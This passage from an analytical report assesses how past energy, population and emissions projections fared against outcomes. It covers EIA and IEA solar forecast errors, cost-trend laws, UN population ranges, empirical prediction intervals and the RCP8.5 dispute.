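EIA expected too little growth in the early 1990s and far too much a decade later. Part of the later error came from overestimating economic growth. In the 2006 edition, EIA projected that the economy would grow by 3.1 percent a year up to 2019, but it grew by 1.9 percent, so the projected economy was about 20 percent too large. Projected electricity sales in that edition grew about half as fast as the economy. At that ratio, the error in economic growth accounts for roughly half of the 22 percent error in 2019 sales. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes its overestimates of energy use to slower economic growth, later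 efficiency rules and a shift towards activities that use less energy.

EIA also publishes the standard deviation of its errors for each number of years ahead. This measures how much the errors differ from one another, so it can be tiny when every edition is wrong by the same amount. For solar power fourteen years ahead, the standard deviation is only 0.2 percentage points, although the only two editions that reach that far were both 97 percent too low.

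Older American forecasts had a similar upward bias. In a 2002 paper, Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Koomey examined forecasts of US energy use in 2000 made between the 1950s and 1980. Most were too high, largely because forecasters did not foresee how much more efficiently Americans would use energy after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

Prices are much harder to project than quantities. In an earlier edition of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, the average error was 52.9 percent for world oil prices but only 2.9 percent for US petroleum use. People keep cars and boilers for many years, so their energy use responds slowly even when the price is very different from the one EIA assumed. By 2022, the average error for petroleum use had risen to 10.5 percent because the review included projections made much further ahead.

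### Accurate totals, wrong fuels

EIA's 2010 projection of electricity generation in 2019 looks good as a total. The table gives the six main sources in billions of kilowatt-hours.

| Source | Projected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,088 | 965 | +116% |
| Natural gas | 752 | 1,586 | −53% |
| Nuclear | 872 | 809 | +8% |
| Hydroelectric | 300 | 288 | +4% |
| Wind | 199 | 296 | −33% |
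| Solar | 18 | 107 | −83% |
| Total | 4,229 | 4,051 | +4% |

The absolute errors add up to 55 percent of actual generation. They cancel in the total partly because generation has to meet demand, so a model that overestimates coal's share must underestimate the share of something else. But the mix matters a great deal to a mining company or a climate negotiator, and the small error in the total would not have helped either.

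The main cause was shale gas, which drillers learned to extract much more cheaply from about 2008. EIA says that production in some years exceeded even its case for high oil and gas supply. Cheap gas then displaced coal. The 2022 review states in one sentence that EIA overestimated gas-fired generation, but the tables show that its projections were too low in 92 percent of comparisons.

In a 2006 paper, James Winebrake and Denys Sakva also found that errors in different sectors cancelled out. In five-year forecasts that EIA made between 1982 and 1998, the average signed error for total energy use was 0.1 percent. Forecasts of industrial use were 5.9 percent too high on average, and forecasts of transport use were 4.5 percent too low. Winebrake and Sakva found no sign that the forecasts for individual sectors had improved over two decades.

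The errors did not keep canceling out. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* (2014) found that 80.9 percent of the agency's projections of total energy use since 1994 had been too high, with an average error of 6.8 percent. Eight years later, 81.3 percent were too high and the average error had risen to 9.2 percent.

### Revisions in the same direction

A forecaster who uses all the available information should revise upwards about as often as downwards, because any foreseeable change should already be in the forecast. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests a flaw in the forecasting, and a reader can spot it long before the target year. The table shows EIA's projections for 2021, in billions of kilowatt-hours.

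| Edition | Coal | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2,554 | 3.5 |
| 2010 | 2,117 | 18.7 |
| 2013 | 1,663 | 37.6 |
| 2016 | 1,347 | 115.1 |
| 2019 | 1,015 | 156.4 |
| Actual | 899 | 163.7 |

Between the 2007 and 2020 editions, EIA revised the coal figure 13 times, 12 of them downward. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about three times in a thousand. By 2012, EIA had cut the figure five times in a row, and that year's projection was still 89 percent too high.

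EIA's projections assume unchanged laws, so a revision that follows a new law does not show that the model was wrong. But EIA says that new laws have generally reduced the energy needed per dollar of output, and it overestimated that ratio in 96 percent of comparisons. A reader who wants a forecast would therefore need to adjust the projections for likely new laws.

Recurring errors like these do end, sometimes with an overcorrection. EIA's 2020 edition overestimated 2021 solar generation by about 11 percent and underestimated coal generation by 5 percent.

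### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The best-known recurring error is in the IEA's projections for solar panels. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted projections from 13 editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, published over a 16-year period, against the actual figures, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017). He found that the agency had assumed in every edition since 2002 that the solar industry would hardly grow or would even shrink.

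His graph shows annual additions, the capacity that the world installs each year, in gigawatts (GW). The actual line climbs steeply. Each projection starts from a recent point on that line and then runs nearly flat. The IEA thus corrected the starting level in every edition but not the assumption about growth, and the next edition had to start higher again. These are some of the figures:

- In 2012, the agency projected average additions of no more than 26 GW a year until 2035, according to Energi og Klima's *IEA misses the point on solar*. The industry had installed 27.4 GW in 2011.
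- In early 2016, it projected 50 GW for that year, with additions levelling off and starting to decline from 2017, as ScienceAlert reports.
- In 2018, when the world was installing about 100 GW a year, it projected a slow decline to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

The world installed 593 GW in 2024, about 23 times the average annual addition in the 2012 projection. That projection has a skill score of about zero against a baseline of "no change in annual additions", because it was nearly the same as that baseline.

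Extrapolating recent growth, the usual alternative, would have been just as bad. Solar had been growing by more than 60 percent a year since 2005. If additions had continued to grow at 60 percent, they would have passed 12,000 GW in 2024, about 21 times the actual figure. Actual growth averaged 27 percent a year. Any steady growth rate between zero and 33 percent would have come closer to the 2024 figure than the IEA did, so to do better, a forecaster only had to expect growth to slow without stopping.

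Researchers at LUT University in Finland checked every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. In a column for pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer report that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. Even in the 2022 edition's Net Zero scenario, the most ambitious, solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, only a little more than was added in 2024.

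The LUT researchers advocate an energy system that runs entirely on renewables, and their own scenarios have overestimated solar capacity, the opposite of the IEA's error. One from 2017 had solar capacity reaching 3,513 GW by 2025. The world had 1,608 GW at the end of 2023, and adding about 600 GW a year since then gives roughly 2,800 GW by the end of 2025. But the IEA's shortfall is clear from its own published figures, regardless of how accurate the LUT scenarios are.

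Pielke's *Hits and Misses* uses the LUT data to examine other fuels. The IEA projected a huge expansion of coal power in its 2006 to 2008 editions but had cut that projection substantially by 2010. Nuclear generation has fallen short of every climate-goal scenario since 2010. As in the American outlooks, projections of the total were more accurate than projections for individual fuels.

### How much of the miss was policy?

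The IEA defends its scenarios as conditional on policy. If governments subsidised solar power more than a scenario assumed, the projection could be right under the policies it assumed even though the world installed much more. Climate modellers make the same defence when emissions differ from their assumptions, and scorers can test it in a similar way.

One test uses the agency's own scenarios to estimate the effect of policy. Koomey found that in the 2018 edition, moving from New Policies to the much stronger Sustainable Development Scenario roughly doubled annual solar additions by 2040. Actual additions in 2024 were about six times the New Policies level. Even if stronger policy had produced the full doubling by 2024, a factor of about three would remain unexplained, and policy would account for only about 40 percent of the miss on a logarithmic scale. Pielke's comparison supports the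 same conclusion, since actual solar additions far exceeded the climate-goal scenarios, which assume stronger policies than most governments adopted.

In the 2010 to 2015 editions of EIA's projections for the United States, solar generation rises until 2016 and then slows sharply or stops, because the main federal tax credit was due to shrink at the end of that year. After Congress extended the credit in December 2015, EIA raised its projection of solar generation in 2021 from 52 to 115 billion kilowatt-hours, closing 56 percent of the gap to the actual 164 billion. EIA was also revising its other renewable energy inputs at the time, so the credit probably explains at most about half of the gap.

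Much of the remaining error came from costs. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) looked at 2,905 scenarios from nine teams that build combined models of energy and the economy. On average, the scenarios had solar costs falling by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, or 23 percent over the decade. None had them falling by as much as 6 percent a year, or 46 percent over the decade. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, or 80 percent over the decade. The paper also found that the IEA's cost projections were much too high, even in the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation.

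Many of these modellers set a floor on future costs, and actual solar costs fell below one floor after another. They restricted the models because, when a technology gets cheaper as people build more of it, a program that searches for the cheapest energy system may add it faster than any real industry could. But Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the floors, and errors in the limits always bias the results towards less solar power at higher cost.

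Koomey points out that flat additions are also hard to reconcile with falling costs. Solar panels have historically become 20 to 25 percent cheaper with each doubling of the total ever made. The world had about 500 GW in 2018, so adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would bring the total to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings. Panels would then cost 40 to 50 percent less, yet the projected annual additions stay the same.

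Neither test separates policy from cost completely. Subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere created much of the demand that made panels cheaper, and the model's estimate of what policy can achieve depends on its cost assumptions. Still, the policy defence explains at most about half of the miss in these two cases. The agency has moved closer to its critics' view. IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024) says that policies and targets "are not the only forces" behind clean energy and that there are "strong cost drivers".

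The IEA has also raised its projections. *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) reports that it increased its short-term forecast for wind and solar by 25 percent within six months. Its main projection of solar capacity in 2030 rose from 2,550 GW in the 2021 edition to 4,699 GW in the 2023 edition. In the 2025 edition's stated-policies scenario, solar power grows by 344 percent by 2035 (Evans and Nam, 2025, *IEA*). The less favourable Current Policies Scenario still has flat annual additions, which TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* puts at about 540 GW a year, similar to 2024.

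pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the IEA cut its forecast of renewable additions for 2025 to 2030 by 5 percent, mainly because of solar. This may mean the long run of upward revisions is over, though one cut is little evidence.

### Forecasting from cost trends

A different approach is to extend the cost trend itself. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, from his work on aircraft, that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

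cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where A and w are constants for each technology. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a w of 0.32 means a 20 percent fall. The main rival is a general form of Moore's law, the old rule about the number of transistors on a chip. It makes cost depend only on time:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

where B is the starting cost, m the yearly rate of decline and t the number of years.

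If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, the two laws give the same forecast, with w equal to m/g. They differ only when that rate changes. Way and colleagues report that solar costs fell by nearly 10 percent a year while output grew by 44 percent a year, which gives a w of about 0.29, or an 18 percent fall in cost each time cumulative production doubles.

Researchers back-test such laws by choosing a past year, hiding all later data, making a forecast and comparing it with what followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this with six formulas and 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two overfitted the data, matching past costs well but forecasting so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves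 predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law was too optimistic about a technology, the other usually was as well.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that never wear off. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error is

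(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

in units of the technology's usual yearly variation, squared. The h term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The h²/m term comes from the error in the estimated trend, which carries the forecast further off course every year. With five yearly changes, a ten-year forecast has an expected squared error of 60, or a typical error of 7.7 times the usual yearly variation. With 33 changes, the typical error falls to 3.7 times.

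They checked this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Allowing each year's shock to carry over partly into the next year removed most of the difference. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. For solar panels, they forecast that costs would keep falling by about 10 percent a year from 2013, with a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

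Way and colleagues then back-tested a version of Wright's law on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Most of the later costs for the first three fell inside the 95 percent ranges, but the forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate. This was an input-corrected comparison, because they gave the model actual production. A real forecaster has to project production too, and the 60 percent growth example shows how wrong that projection can be. These studies are also only partly independent, because Farmer co-wrote all four and they draw largely on the same collection of cost data.

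### Where the trend failed

Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind have grown since, but its output then levelled off, so a forecast that extended the growth would have been far too high. Farmer and Lafond show that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three, and they cite a study which found that expert forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

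Nuclear power is also missing from their back-test. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear power, crude oil and gas pipelines, because their full cost histories showed no statistically significant improvement. This was reasonable for studying technologies that improve, but a forecaster in 1965, without the full history, could not have known to exclude nuclear power. The back-tests therefore give good evidence that an established decline in cost tends to continue, but much weaker evidence that a new technology's cost will decline. Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation.

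## Whether the published ranges contained what happened

Many agencies publish a range around their central projection, and a planner sizing a reservoir or a pension fund may need the range more than the central figure. But publishers mean three different things by a range, and a scorer can't test all three in the same way.

### Three kinds of range

A set of scenarios shows what a model produces under different inputs. Herman Kahn, whose group at the RAND Corporation introduced the term "scenario" in the 1960s, later said they chose it "to deglamorize the concept". In the passage that Pielke quotes, Kahn adds that there is no reason in advance to take a scenario seriously. A scorer can check whether a scenario's assumptions were consistent and plausible at the time, and whether the outcome fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. The publisher never promised that it would, but if it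 didn't, anyone who treated the outer scenarios as limits was misled.

Publishers place high and low scenarios, called variants, on either side of a central projection to suggest a reasonable range. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) calls such ranges ill defined, because demographers give them no probability and don't say whether they should contain each year's value or only the long-run average. For American fertility, a range that reliably contains the long-run average needs to be only about 60 percent as wide as one that contains each year's value. A scorer can count how often outcomes fell between the variants and check whether the variants for different quantities are consistent with one another.

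A probability interval comes with a stated chance of containing the outcome, so a scorer can test both its coverage and its sharpness.

### The UN's high and low variants

The National Research Council compared the variants in nine editions of the UN's population projections, published since 1960, with actual populations between 1965 and 1995. The world total fell between the high and low variants in 70 percent of cases. It did so about half the time in projections 5 or 10 years ahead, and almost always in those 15 or more years ahead. For the seven regions, the share was under 20 percent at 5 years and rose to 40 percent at 20 years or more.

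The longer projections did better, even though errors grow with time, because the UN's variants start from the same population and differ only in fertility. After five years the variants have hardly separated, and most of the error at that stage comes from the starting figure.

The Council also built its own 95 percent intervals from the errors in four past UN editions. The table gives the width of each range as a percentage of the central projection, using medians for countries and regions.

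| Projection | 95% interval from past errors | UN high–low range |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large countries, 10 years ahead | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| 13 large countries, 50 years ahead | 73 | 31 |
| 10 regions, 50 years ahead | 45 | 32 |
| World, 50 years ahead | 22 | 32 |

The UN's range is about as wide for the world as for a single country, because the high variant assumes high fertility everywhere at once. Since 1970, errors in different regions have been almost uncorrelated (the median correlation is 0.08), so many cancel in the world total. The range was therefore much too narrow for countries and probably too wide for the world. The Council's intervals have a different weakness, which is that they are based only on errors from projections of 30 years or less.

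High and low variants can also give ranges that are inconsistent with one another, and no single pair suits every quantity. In 1992 the US Census Bureau gave a range of ±26 percent for the working-age population in 2050 and ±27 percent for people aged 65 and over, but only ±3 percent for the ratio between them. If the two errors were independent, the range for the ratio would be about ±37 percent. The Bureau's range for the ratio was narrow because its high variant combined high fertility and immigration with low mortality, which raised both groups together. The US Social Security actuaries instead combined high fertility with high mortality, and got a wide range for the ratio but a narrow one for the total population.

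### The UN's probability intervals

The UN issued its first official probabilistic projections in July 2014, according to *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015). They use models by the statistician Adrian Raftery and colleagues, which estimate from the history of many countries how fertility and life expectancy tend to change. A computer then generates many possible futures for each country and runs the cohort-component calculation on each one. The 80 percent interval contains the middle 80 percent of the results.

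The official intervals are only twelve years old, so evidence about longer periods has to come from fitting the model to data up to some past year and counting how many later values fall inside its intervals. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018) did this for fertility. The 80 percent intervals of the method then in use contained 74.0 percent of outcomes, and the 95 percent intervals contained 86.7 percent. Outcomes fell outside the wider interval more than two and a half times as often as they should have. The method had treated past fertility figures as exact, although many countries lack complete birth registration. The intervals of a revised version that allowed for errors in those figures contained 79.6 and 94.5 percent of outcomes.

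Tests on population totals gave mixed results. In *Forecasting Net Migration By Age* (2024), which tested a new method of projecting migration, 80 percent intervals contained 80.3 percent of the populations of three broad age groups between 2011 and 2020. *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016) found that 80 percent intervals contained 97 percent of total populations for 2010–2015, missing only Swaziland, so those intervals were too wide, at least over five years.

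The review *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* concludes from such tests that the UN's models are well calibrated. The recovery built into the fertility model is more doubtful. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) compared that model's forecasts from 1995, 2000 and 2006 with those of their own neural network, which assumes no recovery. The two were about equally accurate overall, but the network's central forecasts were better where fertility was already below 1.5 births per woman. Its intervals also had slightly better Winkler scores. The Winkler score adds an interval's width to a penalty for any miss, so a forecaster can't improve it just by widening every range. For an 80 percent interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest edge.

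Raftery's team first estimated the recovery in fertility from 21 countries where it had already risen again, 19 of them in Europe. Ciganda and colleagues count 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. It later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but in 32 of those 40 it has since dropped back below 1.5.

An interval also leaves out the chance that the whole model is wrong. *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results*, by the blogger endtropy, quotes the UN's comparison of its projection for 2100 with a 2020 one from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. The UN's 95 percent interval runs from 9.0 to 11.4 billion. IHME's central figure of 8.8 billion is just below that interval, and IHME's own interval, from 6.8 to 11.8 billion, is about twice as wide. The economists who expect a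 peak of 9 billion in 2056 would also put the population in 2100 below the UN's interval. *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia* (Swanson, 2025) used another method and got a world forecast similar to the UN's, but with more uncertainty.

### Energy scenarios that were too narrow

The US Energy Information Administration's projections include side cases around the Reference case, such as high and low oil prices. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) compared the range from the lowest to the highest case in each edition from 2003 to 2014, excluding 2009, with what happened up to 2015. Across 18 quantities, and mostly over horizons of less than a decade, the range contained 13.7 percent of outcomes on average.

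EIA doesn't promise that its side cases will contain the actual outcome. Each side case changes only one or a few assumptions, so it stays closer to the Reference case than a future in which several things change together. But EIA wrote in its 2017 edition that it "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections" by developing side cases, which encourages readers to treat them as a guide to the likely error.

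Kaack and colleagues compared the side cases with four kinds of interval. Two used all of EIA's past errors, one unchanged and the other shifted so that the median error was zero. The third used a normal distribution with the same spread as the past errors. The fourth based its spread on how much the quantity had changed over periods as long as the forecast, which suits a forecaster without a long record. They built the intervals from data up to 2002 and scored them on later editions with the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards calibration and sharpness.

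The bell curve based on past errors did best for 9 of the 18 quantities and beat the side cases for all 18. The side cases did little better than the Reference case on its own. Even under a lenient reading, in which the outcome should fall within the farthest side case only 68 percent of the time, the side cases did clearly worse than the best interval for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

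### Turning past errors into an interval

Suppose EIA projects electricity sales of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours ten years ahead. To put an interval around the figure, an analyst can do the following:

1. Collect the percentage errors of all earlier projections made the same number of years ahead, since errors grow with time.
2. Calculate their standard deviation, s. For electricity sales at this distance, Kaack and colleagues give 0.080, or 8 percent.
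3. Choose a multiplier, z, from the bell curve. It is 1.28 for 80 percent and 1.96 for 95 percent.
4. Convert the errors back into outcomes:

low end = projection / (1 + zs)

high end = projection / (1 − zs)

For the 95 percent interval, zs is 0.157, so the range is 3,458 to 4,744. The 80 percent interval is 3,628 to 4,456. Both extend further above the projection than below it because EIA measures its errors as a share of the actual value. For prices, which can double or halve, Kaack and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio between projection and outcome.

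The procedure takes little work and needs no access to the model. It does need a record of old forecasts, and a thirty-year record provides very few separate thirty-year tests. The National Research Council mentions using the errors that a simple baseline forecast would have made instead. For countries, assuming a constant growth rate would have produced about a third more error than the published projections, so it would give a usable if slightly wide interval. For the world total, however, it would have produced about nine times as much error.

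### When the process changes

An interval built this way is reliable only if future errors resemble past ones. For example, EIA's 2010 projection put coal-fired generation in 2021 at 2,117 billion kilowatt-hours. Kaack and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.207 for coal consumption projected this far ahead. Power plants burn most American coal, so the same figure can be applied to generation, which gives a 95 percent interval of 1,506 to 3,562. Actual generation was 899. Nothing in the earlier errors indicated that a shale gas boom was coming. The interval missed even though its standard deviation includes errors up to 2015, which were not available in 2010.

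The projection was 6.5 standard deviations too high. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a miss that large is less than one in a billion, which mainly shows that the normal distribution is wrong for extreme errors. With the same standard deviation but tails that shrink exponentially, the chance is about one in 10,000. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) had examined errors in forecasts for more than 170 parts of the US energy sector and similarly found that the normal distribution gave the wrong frequency for extreme outcomes. Triangular distributions did worse, because they give such outcomes no probability. The paper proposed a one-parameter alternative.

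Kaack and colleagues note that Shlyakhter's team didn't test the calibration of its intervals. They agree that a bell curve may understate extreme errors, but found it hard to improve on for most quantities. An analyst can reasonably use a bell curve to plan for ordinary years, but not to assess the risk of ruin.

Kaack and colleagues also tried correcting for bias, since EIA's errors often ran in one direction for years. The correction improved the central projection for only two of the 18 quantities, coal production and household energy use. EIA had overestimated coal prices for a long period, for example, and then underestimated them for another. By the time a forecaster has a long record of one-sided errors, it may have fixed the cause or the trend may have turned.

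Forecast errors can also get larger. Steven Davis of the University of California, Irvine, said in WGBH's *energy supplies and prices have grown more unpredictable* (2018) that energy predictions had got worse, partly because of fracking. If he is right, intervals based on older errors will be too narrow.

Statistical intervals outside energy have also contained the outcome less often than they should. *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* checked 200 intervals for the Nordic countries, each meant to contain the number of cases with 95 percent probability. Ten years later, 52 percent of them contained the actual number. Coverage was 84 percent for the quarter of intervals with the fewest cases and 26 percent for the quarter with the most. This is probably because the intervals allowed for chance variation, which matters most when cases are few, but not enough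 for a change in the trend.

### Emissions scenarios and the dispute over RCP8.5

The IPCC has used several families of emissions scenarios since 1990, generally without assigning them probabilities. The team that developed the 2000 family presented all its scenarios as equally sound. Stephen Schneider objected that users, who knew less than the developers, would then make up their own probabilities. The developers answered that emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, so there is no frequency from which to estimate a probability.

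Jiesper Pedersen and colleagues compared four generations of emissions scenarios with emissions up to 2018, and found that global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had stayed near the middle of the scenarios' ranges. This is a modest success, because the ranges are wide, running from deep cuts to rapid growth.

Matthew Burgess and colleagues, Pielke among them, set a harder test in 2021. They looked only at baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy, and found that emissions between 2005 and 2017 had grown more slowly than projected. To find out why, they used an identity named after the economist Yoichi Kaya:

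emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

Slower growth in GDP per person explained most of the gap. If income per person grows one percentage point a year more slowly for 12 years, emissions end up about 11 percent lower with the same technology and population. The gap is compatible with Pedersen's result, since emissions can be in the middle of the full range of scenarios and still be below the baseline ones.

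RCP8.5, published in 2011, has caused more argument than any other scenario. Its name refers to a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, more than twice the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Its developers intended it as a high case, but many later papers called it "business as usual". In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called that label misleading. The scenario generally requires coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, and they thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming rather than nearly 5°C.

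Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that cumulative emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1 percent, and that RCP8.5 was still the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that energy agencies expected much lower fossil emissions than RCP8.5, and that the match relied on emissions from land use, which are far less certain. The 1 percent match is also weak evidence because the pathways had only begun to separate by 2020. As with World3's scenarios, a good fit to one does little to rule out the others.

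There are two better reasons to keep a very high scenario. Warming could release more carbon from soils and forests than expected, so lower emissions could still produce a high forcing. A strong forcing also makes a model's response easier to distinguish from natural variation. Neither reason makes the scenario likely. Pielke, a long-standing critic, calls its continued use a scandal. He points out that the International Energy Agency had cut its coal projections by 2010, a year before RCP8.5 appeared in a journal. That was an early reason for doubt, though one agency's revision couldn't settle the matter. Coal use has since reached new records, but it has grown far less than RCP8.5 requires.

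Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set, seven scenarios for the next generation of climate models. They judged the emissions in the previous top scenario implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions, so they lowered the top of the range. They also raised the bottom, because many of the old low paths required cuts in the 2020s that governments and companies had not made. The new range is narrower, but it still has no probabilities.

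### Too wide to use, or wide in the wrong direction

For oil prices ten years ahead, Kaack and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.965 in logarithms. A 95 percent interval therefore extends a factor of 6.6 either side of the projection, so for a projection of $80 a barrel it runs from about $12 to $530. That range may well reflect the real uncertainty, and it gives an investor reason not to rely on the $80. But it can't help an oil company choose between projects, because the company would drill almost everywhere at the top of the range and almost nowhere at the bottom. Compute-based AI models have the same problem because their thresholds span many orders of magnitude.

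Forecasters who published a narrow range had often varied an input that mattered less than one they held fixed. The UN's variants change only fertility, although Bulatao traced more than half of the error in country projections to the starting population and migration. Wider fertility assumptions would have covered more outcomes without representing those sources of error, and would have made the projected numbers of children far too uncertain. Hansen's three scenarios varied emissions but shared one climate sensitivity, and energy modellers varied policy while the cost of solar panels fell below anything they had assumed.

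Modellers tend to vary the inputs that people already argue about, such as oil prices or birth rates. A breakdown of the errors in past projections is a better guide to which inputs to vary. For a country with poor censuses and heavy migration, a demographer using it would publish one projection with a different starting population and another with a different migration rate before adding a third with different fertility.

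## Which features went with useful projections

Projections of world population and global temperature held up better than projections of fuel shares, prices or industrial decline. Four families of models are too few to prove why. Comparisons within a family are more informative because the modeller and the method stay the same while the subject changes.

### Seven features compared

The last column judges how well the record supports the idea that the feature matters for accuracy.

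| Feature | World3 | Climate models | Population projections | Energy outlooks | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving subject | Population yes, industry less so | Yes, for global temperature | Yes, above all for adults | Total use yes, prices and new technologies no | Strong |
| Structure resting on physics or accounting | Partly, with many judged relationships | Mostly physics | Accounting | Accounting, plus assumed costs and growth limits | Moderate |
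| Dependence on human choices | High | High for emissions, low for the response to them | High for births and migration, lower for deaths | High | Moderate (less is better) |
| Number of free parameters | Dozens | Few in early models, many in later ones | Many rates, mostly measured | Very many | Weak (fewer is better) |
| Source of inputs | Almost all calculated inside | Emissions or gas concentrations from outside | Assumed birth, death and migration rates | Economic growth, oil prices and laws from outside | Moderate (recent, measured inputs are better) |
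| Breadth of range | From collapse to stability | Wide for emissions, often a single sensitivity | Fertility variants, then probability intervals | Narrow side cases | Weak |
| Frequency of revision | 1972, 1992 and 2004 | With each IPCC report | About every two years | Almost every year | Very weak |

The evidence that slow-moving subjects went with useful projections is strong because the pattern appears within two families of projections. UN demographers projected the number of working-age adults far better than the number of small children. In one early review, EIA's average error for oil prices was 18 times its error for petroleum use.

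The case for physics comes mainly from climate models. Hausfather and colleagues evaluated 17 projections and found that the forcing was significantly stronger or weaker than observed in eight, while the response to forcing was inconsistent with observations in only three. This difference somewhat overstates how much better the physics did than the forcing assumptions, because two of the eight were scenarios that Hansen's team had meant to be extreme. Accounting is a weaker safeguard, because the assumed rates can still be wrong.

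Death rates contributed less than births or migration to errors in projected country populations. They depend less on personal decisions, but they also tend to change slowly, and the record isn't enough to fully separate these two explanations.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to whether a model's projections will be useful. A population projection has a separate rate for each age group in each country, but demographers measure most of the starting values rather than tuning them to produce the right total. The 2023 refit of World3, by contrast, tuned its parameters to the same series that the model was supposed to explain.

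Outside inputs make a projection's errors easier to trace, but they don't make it accurate. Recent data help more with accuracy. The National Research Council found that demographers projected fertility and life expectancy more accurately for countries with recent surveys or censuses.

The evidence that wider ranges went with more useful projections is weak, because many publishers varied the wrong input. Frequent revision did little to remove a persistent error, as EIA's long run of cuts to its coal projections shows. Demographers' forecasts did improve for a time. The National Research Council cites work by Nathan Keyfitz showing that UN forecasts from the late 1960s had about two-thirds the error of those from the late 1950s. The Council found no improvement as large afterwards.

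### Chance, survivorship and easy subjects

With seven features and four families, something will probably seem to explain the results. Suppose two families did well and two did badly, and someone tosses a coin to decide whether to mark each family as having each feature. Any one feature would match the results 1 time in 16, and at least one of the seven would match 36 percent of the time. The families also overlap, since climate modellers use emissions scenarios that assume a future population and energy supply.

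Survivorship is another problem. When dozens of people publish different forecasts, one is likely to be close, and people remember the ones that came true. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) plotted dozens of projections from the 1970s of American energy use in 2000. Actual use was at the very bottom of the range. The famous exception, not included in that collection, is the "soft path" scenario by the energy analyst Amory Lovins, which got the total almost exactly right. But in his scenario energy use was falling by 2000, when it was actually growing, and renewables supplied 26 percent of it, when they actually supplied 7 percent.

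A projection can also look accurate because of the year in which it is checked. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future projected American energy use in 1980 almost perfectly. It missed both the fast growth of the 1960s and the slowdown after the oil embargo, and the two errors cancelled. Its medium projection for 2000 was 37 percent too high.

An easy subject also makes a model look better than it is. World population and global temperature have both risen fairly smoothly for decades, so even a mediocre model can come close and easily beat a forecast of "no change".

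### Ascher's appraisal

In *Forecasting* (1978), the classic comparison across fields, the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of national trends in population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He compared forecasts of the same quantity by method, by the kind of institution that made them and by how far ahead they looked.

Ascher concluded that what mattered most was a forecaster's core assumptions about the conditions in which a trend would unfold, such as whether families would stay small or energy would stay cheap. The forecasting method mostly worked out the consequences of assumptions the forecaster had already chosen. Crude methods did well enough when those assumptions were sound, but using a more sophisticated method seldom helped a forecaster whose assumptions were bad.

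He also found that accuracy fell as the target date moved further away. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) reports that he considered this the most significant factor in a model's accuracy. The two findings are compatible because assumptions have more time to go out of date in a longer forecast.

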